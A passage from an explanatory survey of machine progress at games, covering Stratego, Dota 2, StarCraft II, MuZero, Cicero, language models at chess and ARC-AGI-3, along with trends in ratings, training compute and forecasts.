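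This is good evidence of superhuman play, much better than the evidence for DeepNash. But it does not rule out an unusual weakness like the one the ring attack exploits in KataGo. DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer worked, so the two programs could not play each other.

Sokota and colleagues estimated that Ataraxos also cost far less to train than DeepNash. They used 2025 prices for both programs and relied partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long DeepNash took to train.

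| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 Google TPU nodes | 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus 4 for the belief network |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, plus 4 days for the belief network |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

Part of the saving came from the team's faster simulator, which processed millions of moves per second. Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games, so its learning method was more efficient.

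The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Without search, the program won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it beat Niemeijer by only 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws. The team also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

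### Other hidden-information games in 2026

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand their territory on a map they can only partly see. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (June 2026), describes a program that learned the game from wins and losses in seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings while it played on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The longer match is convincing, but the shorter one is less certain, because a program only as strong as its opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

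Progress in bridge has been slower. A program beat world champions in 2022, but according to Clubic they played a simplified version without the bidding, the stage where partners use a limited set of bids to tell each other about their hidden cards.

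## From StarCraft to language models that play games, 2018 to 2026

Chess, Go and Stratego players take turns and can stop to think. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are video games that run continuously and hide much of the map, so a program has to act several times a second on incomplete information. OpenAI trained neural networks to play Dota 2, and DeepMind trained them to play StarCraft II. Both companies used reinforcement learning, and their networks played without tree search.

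### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a "hero", collects gold to make it stronger, and helps attack the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that chose an action on every fourth frame. A 45-minute game required about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. For each decision, the program received about 16,000 values and had 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

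The network had about 159 million weights, most of them in a recurrent layer that carried information forward from earlier in the game. Five copies with identical weights controlled the five heroes, and one input to each copy identified its hero. The network gave every action a probability, and the program picked an action at random according to these probabilities.

A win or loss at the end of a game gives little guidance about 20,000 decisions. The researchers therefore added rewards for events such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the other team earned. As in DQN, a factor γ reduced the value of later rewards. Berner and colleagues measured how far into the future rewards still mattered by

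H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, H is 190 seconds, or about three minutes. When they continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, the program won more often, so it could learn from consequences that came thousands of decisions later.

Training took 180 days, spread over ten months. It used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² operations. In 80% of the games the latest version played itself, and in the rest it played older versions.

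During those months, the game's publisher changed the rules and the researchers changed the network. They transferred the learned weights to an altered network more than twenty times instead of starting again. They later trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. It needed two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the computing power used for the original therefore went into developing the system while training it.

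On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. An equally strong team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the match was weak evidence that the program was better than OG. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Most of the opponents were far below OG's level, but there were 3,193 teams and they could try any strategy. Only 29 teams beat the program, at least one of them more than once.

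These games used a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and the researchers removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided the order in which heroes bought items and abilities. The results show, at most, superhuman play in this restricted version.

The program also received game data directly, without having to interpret a picture, and had all the available information at every decision. A person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this biased the comparison significantly, but they did not test a version that had to look around as people do. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues gave about 250 milliseconds as typical for human vision and had no reliable figure for professional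 Dota players.

### AlphaStar and the argument about speed

Speed caused a bigger dispute in StarCraft II, in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army of many units. DeepMind first trained its program, AlphaStar, to imitate human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that with this training alone, AlphaStar won 95% of games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human gold-league player, a middling rank.

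AlphaStar then improved by playing in a league of programs. To stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, the league kept old versions as opponents and included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. The main programs had to learn to beat all of them. The final league trained twelve programs at a time, each on 32 of Google's chips, for 44 days.

In January 2019 DeepMind showed ten games in which an early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Critics objected that these were not fair contests of strategy. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents, but it acted much faster in important fights, and its clicks never missed. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while the professionals had to move a camera around.

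Komincz won a live game against a version that had to move a camera. The result supported the critics, but that version had also trained for less time, so the camera may not fully explain its loss.

Earlier programs also had advantages in speed, but according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, none had come close to the overall skill of top players. DeepMind nevertheless changed the conditions for the final AlphaStar, which used a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. This limit prevented long bursts of rapid actions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes these conditions as professionally approved.

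Under these limits, AlphaStar played the full game online and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of StarCraft's races (the playable sides). It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Nature Asia called it the first program to reach the top tier of human play in a professional esport without simplifying the game. OpenAI Five had played a simplified game. Reaching Grandmaster did not make AlphaStar superhuman, because some Grandmasters are much better than others. It also played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and prepare.

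### MuZero

AlphaZero needed the rules of chess to look ahead, because its search had to work out the position after each move. DQN did not need the rules of an Atari game, but it could not look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which learned a model of each game and used that model to look ahead.

MuZero's network has three parts:

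- The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search applies the second part repeatedly to simulate a sequence of actions without playing them in the real game. Suppose that in an Atari game MuZero predicts no reward for moving left, followed by a state worth 3.0, and a reward of 1 for moving right, followed by a state worth 1.5. With γ = 0.99, moving left is worth 0 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97 and moving right is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The search therefore favors moving left, even though only moving right brings an immediate reward.

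To train the network, the program takes a position from a stored game and feeds in the next few actions that were played. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with what happened later, and the predicted move probabilities with those the search produced at the time. Backpropagation then adjusts all three parts of the network together. The hidden state needs to contain only what helps predict rewards, values and move probabilities. It doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so the model can ignore a flickering background that has no effect on the score.

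MuZero set a new standard on Atari games and kept AlphaZero's superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go. It played without knowing the rules only in the sense that it had to learn what each move would lead to. The program was told which moves were legal in the actual position, and the real game supplied the rewards and results. The method was general, but each game still needed a separate training run.

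### Cicero

Language matters as much as planning in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. A program that learned only from games against itself might play well with copies of itself but fail to cooperate with people, who have different habits and expectations.

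In 2022 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, presented Cicero, built at Meta. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and on its own it may propose an attractive plan that makes no sense on the board. Cicero therefore kept the choice of moves separate from the writing of messages:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
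2. A planning procedure looked for better moves for Cicero while assuming that the others would behave roughly as people do.
3. It settled on moves for itself and moves it wanted the other player to make.
4. The language model wrote a message that fitted those moves, and filters rejected messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much.

For example, if the plan was for Cicero's army to enter Belgium with French help, the language model would generate a message to France requesting that help. If France replied that it needed the army elsewhere, Cicero would predict France's moves again and might change its plan.

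Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. If the points in each game add up to a fixed total, a player who scores twice the average of the other six gets a quarter of the total, compared with one seventh for an average player. The results support Bakhtin and colleagues' claim of human-level play, but they do not show that Cicero could beat the best players. They also depended on cooperation from opponents.

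### Language models at chess and poker

Cicero's language model was one part of a system designed for Diplomacy. General-purpose language models learn from huge collections of text that include the records of many chess games, and people soon tried playing chess against them. These models write their moves as text and have no built-in chess rules to prevent illegal moves.

In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested several OpenAI models against chess engines. He estimated that the best of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at about 1750 Elo, the level of a decent club player. It attempted an illegal move in 16% of its games. Assuming 40 moves a game, that is about one move in 230. The models trained to hold conversations, including GPT-4, were much less reliable.

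In August 2025 Google and its data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. The launch announcement, quoted in chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, warned that the models played "not very well". Eight models entered a knockout chess tournament. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4, each by 4–0.

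The first of these wins was weak evidence of how well o3 played chess. A model lost a game if it could not find a legal move in four attempts, and Kimi K2 lost all four games this way within a few moves. After the final, Magnus Carlsen estimated from his impressions of a few games that o3's rating was about 1200 and Grok's about 800, which would make both weaker than an average club player.

A knockout is also a poor way to rank models, because one short match can eliminate a good model. The official ranking therefore came from a separate all-play-all competition. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, while the organisers later mentioned at least 40 in a statement quoted by Chessdom. The models received the position as text, without tools or any check that their moves were legal.

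Stockfish, rated above 3600 against other engines, is far stronger than any of these players. Training explains more of this gap than network design does. DeepMind's chess transformer, trained on Stockfish's evaluations, played far better than these models, even though it did not look ahead and was much smaller than a modern language model. A network trained on text has seen many chess moves but has had much less training in choosing good ones.

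Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to find the members of a hidden group, who lie to avoid discovery. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf, partly by spotting contradictions between what players said and how they voted. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the same two models led all the rankings.

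For poker, Google used two-player no-limit hold'em, the game in which Libratus had beaten professionals. A ranking of language models against one another can place a poor player first, and it does not show how the models would do against a program like Libratus or how much a skilled opponent could win by exploiting their habits.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test with unfamiliar games

Many books and websites cover chess and poker, so a language model may play them partly from memory. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, tried to rule this out with ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games that come without instructions. *Schema* (2026) describes them as puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. The set has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own tests,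 and 55 private ones for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats as a measure of how efficiently it learns. For each completed level, an AI that needs more actions than people receives

score = (h / a)²

where h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level and a is the AI's number. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, taking twice as many actions as people earns only 25% of the credit. If people need 30 actions and the AI needs 300, it gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model solved almost nothing or that it solved some levels very wastefully.

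The best frontier model at the release in March 2026 scored 0.50% after a later rescoring. On 9 July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, and on 24 July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that its models' low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness passes on each new screen, returns the model's moves, and determines what the model can see of its earlier work. According to OpenAI, it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

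OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, a step called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, but both scores came from the same model on the same games.

ARC Prize replied that its standard setup allowed fair comparisons between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, both ways:

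- In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its private reasoning between actions, and compaction shortens long conversations, using features that its own developer designed.

The table gives some of the scores and costs for the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first column shows the setting that controls how much the model reasons, and costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

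| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep, so much of the gain probably came from how it handled the rest of the conversation.

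In the Standard harness, the score rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a very large gain for two months. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

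ARC Prize also says that people can solve all of the games, but an ordinary person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline is a median, so about half of the people who finish a level take more actions than the baseline and lose credit, and anyone who gives up on a level gets no credit for it.

People were much cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game.

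In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the rules and its plans, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a coloured mechanism. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze and then added others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize found that once the leading models worked out a game's mechanics, they usually needed about as many actions as people did. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

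Other companies' models reached similar scores within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November. On 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores should not be compared with the 62.7% from the Standard harness.

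ARC Prize does not claim that a model with a perfect score has general intelligence. The games are small and have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding ability, and that users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks.

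## How fast machines improved at games, and what that measures

The year in which machines overtook people at a game depends on what counts as overtaking. The table therefore gives three dates for each game, using these criteria:

- The first serious program is the earliest with a well-documented record of playing the whole game on a computer. A dash means that no single program marks the start.
- A match win means beating a current or former world champion or, in poker, a group of professionals. A short match counts, even if luck could explain the result.
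- Clear superiority requires a proof, a rating above every human's, or results against leading players that luck cannot easily explain.

| Game | First serious program | First match win | Clear superiority | Neural network in the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Samuel's, 1955 | Chinook, 1994 (by resignation) | Chinook, 1996 | No |
| Chess | Bernstein's, 1957 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Rybka, about 2006 | No |
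| Go | Zobrist's, about 1970 | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes |
| Backgammon | BKG, 1970s | BKG, 1979 | Not established; TD-Gammon was close by 1995 | BKG no, TD-Gammon yes |
| Two-player limit hold'em | – | Polaris, 2008 | Cepheus, 2015 | No |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | – | DeepStack, 2016 | Libratus, 2017 | DeepStack yes, Libratus no |
| Stratego | – | Ataraxos, 2025 | Ataraxos, 2025 | Yes |
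| Dota 2 | – | OpenAI Five, 2019 (restricted game) | Not established for the full game | Yes |
| StarCraft II | – | No formal match | Not established | Yes |

By these criteria, machines have become clearly superior at six of the nine games. Of the programs that established this, only those for Go and Stratego contained a neural network.

The starting dates for chess and Go come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which starts with Alex Bernstein's chess program, run on an IBM 704, and the Go program Albert Zobrist described in a 1970 dissertation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* starts earlier, with a program Alan Turing published in 1951, but Turing had to work out its moves by hand.

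The date when chess programs became superhuman is also open to argument. A page on historic trends by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, uses the 1997 match. The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning the match did not give Deep Blue a higher rating than Kasparov, and chooses 2006 instead. In that year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, while the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list and puts the date at 2005, with Shredder 9.

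The Swedish list rates programs by their games against one another, so its scale may not match the human one. But the best programs were gaining about 50 points a year, so even a mismatch of 100 points would move the date by only about two years.

### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. That count starts from a rating of about 800 for Bernstein's program, taken from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Go programs took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), which could establish only that they had reached beginner level by 1987. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* gives about two decades for backgammon.

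Programs therefore spent decades beating most people while losing to the best. A program that gains 50 rating points a year takes 17 years to go from 2000, the rating of a strong club player, to Kasparov's 2851. Championship matches attract attention only at the end of that period, so progress looks more sudden than it was.

AI Impacts (2020) also estimates about 20 years for StarCraft, though only up to a high professional level, and three years for recognising objects in photographs. The photograph figure is much shorter than the others, but it covers the range from an untrained person to a trained one, which is probably much narrower than the range from a chess beginner to the world champion.

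A single training run can cover the range far faster. AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish in four hours. The 49 years measure how long people took to build fast enough computers and develop good methods, many of which AlphaZero did not use. Once a method exists, the time it needs to learn a game depends mainly on how much hardware it runs on.

### What raised chess ratings

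The ratings below show the pace over six decades. All except Bernstein's come from the Swedish list.

| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | – |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the list | 3558 | 47 |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected several rating lists and found a gain of about 50 points a year over four decades. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and games between programs after that.

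Whether this counts as steady progress depends on the unit of measurement. In Grace's example, a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its search depth and rating rise roughly linearly. Progress may therefore appear to speed up or slow down only because of the scale chosen.

Faster hardware and better algorithms both raised the ratings, and researchers have tried two ways of separating them. Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of historical programs with the computing power each one used. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which is a factor of 10^0.14, so the relationship gives

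0.14 × 242 = 34 points a year

out of the total of 37.6. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% of the variation in Go ratings.

These percentages probably overstate hardware's contribution. Computers got faster every year while programmers kept finding better methods, so a comparison across years tends to count some of the gains from better methods as gains from faster hardware. The lower figure for Go fits its history better, since Monte Carlo tree search and then neural networks brought large gains in a short time.

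The other approach changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess program Belle that differed only in how far they searched. Grace reports that each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. An extra level needed about six times the speed, so the gain was roughly 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 from the historical data.

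Later evidence also suggests that returns diminish. In 2008 the Swedish list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, this eightfold increase should have added about 219. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the difficulty of dividing a search among processors, which had also slowed Deep Blue.

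Running old and new programs on the same machine measures the software's contribution. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Grace concluded that about half of the progress in chess came from hardware, though she called the estimates very noisy.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a similar test on Stockfish. A good desktop processor in 2021 was about eight times as fast as one in 2013, but the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. Hardware explained 30% to 50% of the gain, depending on the measure, and software explained the rest.

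Counting in doublings gives a similar answer. Hardware's factor of eight is three doublings and software's factor of 32 is five, so hardware contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%. The 2021 version had also switched to the NNUE network, so part of the gain attributed to software came from neural networks.

No single split between hardware and software progress holds for the whole history, because each helped the other. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. The hardware was already fast enough, but the software didn't exist yet. Programmers developed it using much faster computers, which let them test small changes over tens of thousands of games.

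### Training compute

For programs that learn, the computing power used in training matters as well as that used in play. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the total number of arithmetic operations used to train hundreds of systems. The annual growth rates here come from dividing each estimate by the previous one and taking the nth root, where n is the number of years between them.

| System | Year | Operations in training | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time |
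|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron | 1957 | 6.9 × 10⁵ | – | – |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.6 times | 17 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 times | 12 months |
| Grok 4, a language model from xAI | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 times | 5 months |

The figure for the Mark I is only loosely comparable with the others, because the machine changed its weights with electric motors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that for some older systems the institute counts whole-number operations instead of the floating-point operations that modern networks use. Epoch AI's list calls Samuel's checkers program "Samuel Neural Checkers", though the program contained no neural network.

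The AlphaGo Zero estimate matters more because two of the growth rates depend on it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 2 × 10²³, some 300 times the figure in the table.

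The difference probably comes from the self-play games, which the lower estimate appears to leave out. In the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of roughly 150 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, so it ran its network about 7 × 10¹² times. It then learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once, so the learning took as much computing as about 2 × 10¹⁰ runs. Producing the games therefore took several hundred times as much computing as learning from them.

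With the higher estimate, training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero and 2.7 a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, so the sharp acceleration in the table almost disappears.

Larger samples are a better guide to the growth in training compute than four famous systems. Sevilla and colleagues studied more than 120 systems and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models, also a doubling about every 6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for leading language models. Growth did accelerate, but the acceleration began around 2010, with deep learning.

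Game-playing programs have had a large influence on estimates of how fast training compute grows. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate group of unusually large systems that begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. They also describe two earlier studies, one of which found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while the other found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. AlphaGo Zero used an exceptionally large amount of compute near the end of the first period, which made growth look steep up to that point and flat over the next few years.

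More compute does not always mean better play. Epoch AI puts Libratus at 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations and Pluribus, which played a game with more players two years later, at 6.6 × 10¹⁶, about 8,000 times less. Even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, most of the reduction must have come from better algorithms.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts about games are useful because it is usually clear whether they came true. The best-known ones were wrong in both directions.

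| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion after 39 years |
| Levy, 1968: no program will beat him in a chess match within ten years | Correct; he won the bet in 1978 |
| Koller and Pfeffer, late 1990s: nobody will probably ever solve full-scale poker | Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015, but the no-limit game remains unsolved |
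| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years or longer | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after 19 years |

David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made his bet with John McCarthy and other AI researchers. Thompson and colleagues quote him as saying that no program was good enough for a formal match until 1977. He won the ten-year bet in 1978 by beating a program called Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½ in the deciding match. He would have lost if the bet had run through 1989, when Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0.

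Simon and Newell had almost no record of progress to extrapolate from. The astrophysicist Piet Hut had more evidence when he made his prediction to the *New York Times*. Grace later found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (one unit of handicap) a year for three decades. The amateur scale runs from 30 kyu for a beginner to 7 dan, about 37 steps of roughly one stone each. At that pace, programs would cross the whole scale in less than 40 years, and by 1997 they had already covered part of it.

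Extrapolation would have done better than Hut's guess, but it would not have predicted how suddenly AlphaGo succeeded. Before AlphaGo's victories, AI Impacts judged from Grace's graph that Go programs were "getting close" to superhuman play. Thompson and colleagues put the long-run gain at 84 Elo points a year. In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, AlphaGo was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, more than eleven years' progress at that rate. AlphaGo also had far more money and hardware behind it than earlier Go programs, most of which were made by individuals, pairs or university groups.

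In 2016, after the match with Lee, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would manage various tasks, several of them in games. They reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The table shows the researchers' median forecasts for when AI would have a 50% chance of success at each task.

| Task | Forecast | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
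| Win the World Series of Poker | About 4 years | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, but not in that tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 6 years | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but did not learn from video |
| Outperform professional testers at all Atari games | About 9 years | Agent57 passed the human baseline on 57 games in 2020 |
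| Beat the best Go players after practising only as many games as they have | About 18 years | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its shorter run in 2017 |

The researchers did reasonably well at predicting roughly when strong programs would appear, but they were too cautious about Atari. However, none of the poker or StarCraft results meets the survey's exact conditions. The Go question is the most revealing because it requires efficient learning as well as strong play. The survey suggested that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, about a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

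### From games to other tasks

Games suit machines unusually well because the rules determine who has won, so a program can score its own practice without human help. Most work has no such test. It may take years to find out whether an engineer's design or a doctor's advice was good, and people may still disagree afterwards.

Practice at chess and Go also takes little time and money, because a computer can reproduce the games exactly. Attempts at tasks in the real world can be slow and expensive. A simulator can speed up practice for some of these tasks, such as steering a robot, but only if it imitates the world accurately.

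Researchers also choose which games to attempt, and successes get more attention than failures. Grace warns that the best-known problems may be those with unusually fast progress, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when people use the measurements to guide their work. OpenAI's Dota 2 matches excluded most of the game's heroes, and the program that beat bridge champions skipped the bidding. A program with a superhuman rating can still have a weakness, as KataGo did.

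Selection is less of a problem for chess. Grace thinks problems that people singled out early are better evidence than problems chosen after some progress. Shannon proposed chess as a test in 1950, when no program could play it, and researchers kept working on it through decades of defeats. Programs also had a long record of failure at Go before 2016.

The best reason to expect progress in games to lead to progress elsewhere is that researchers have reused the learning methods. Chinook's database of endings is useless outside checkers, but backpropagation trained NETtalk to pronounce English, TD-Gammon to play backgammon and AlphaGo to evaluate positions, and it now trains language models. AlphaGo Zero's training loop needed only small changes for chess and shogi. But each program still had to learn its game from the beginning. General-purpose language models that learn unfamiliar games,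 such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are more direct evidence of general ability than another program that masters a single game.

The link between computing power and performance extends beyond games. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. In predicting the shapes of proteins, the same increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, though they had data on computing power for only five systems. As in chess, steady gains required exponential growth in computing. These comparisons are also weakened, like the one for chess, because methods improved along with the computers, and both tasks have precise measures of success.

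Epoch AI has tried to measure general progress directly by combining many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Like an Elo point, an index point doesn't obviously correspond to any amount of useful work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a more concrete unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version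 of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The speed of this trend is uncertain. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon. Over a year, the first rate gives a 17-fold increase and the second about a 7-fold increase. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

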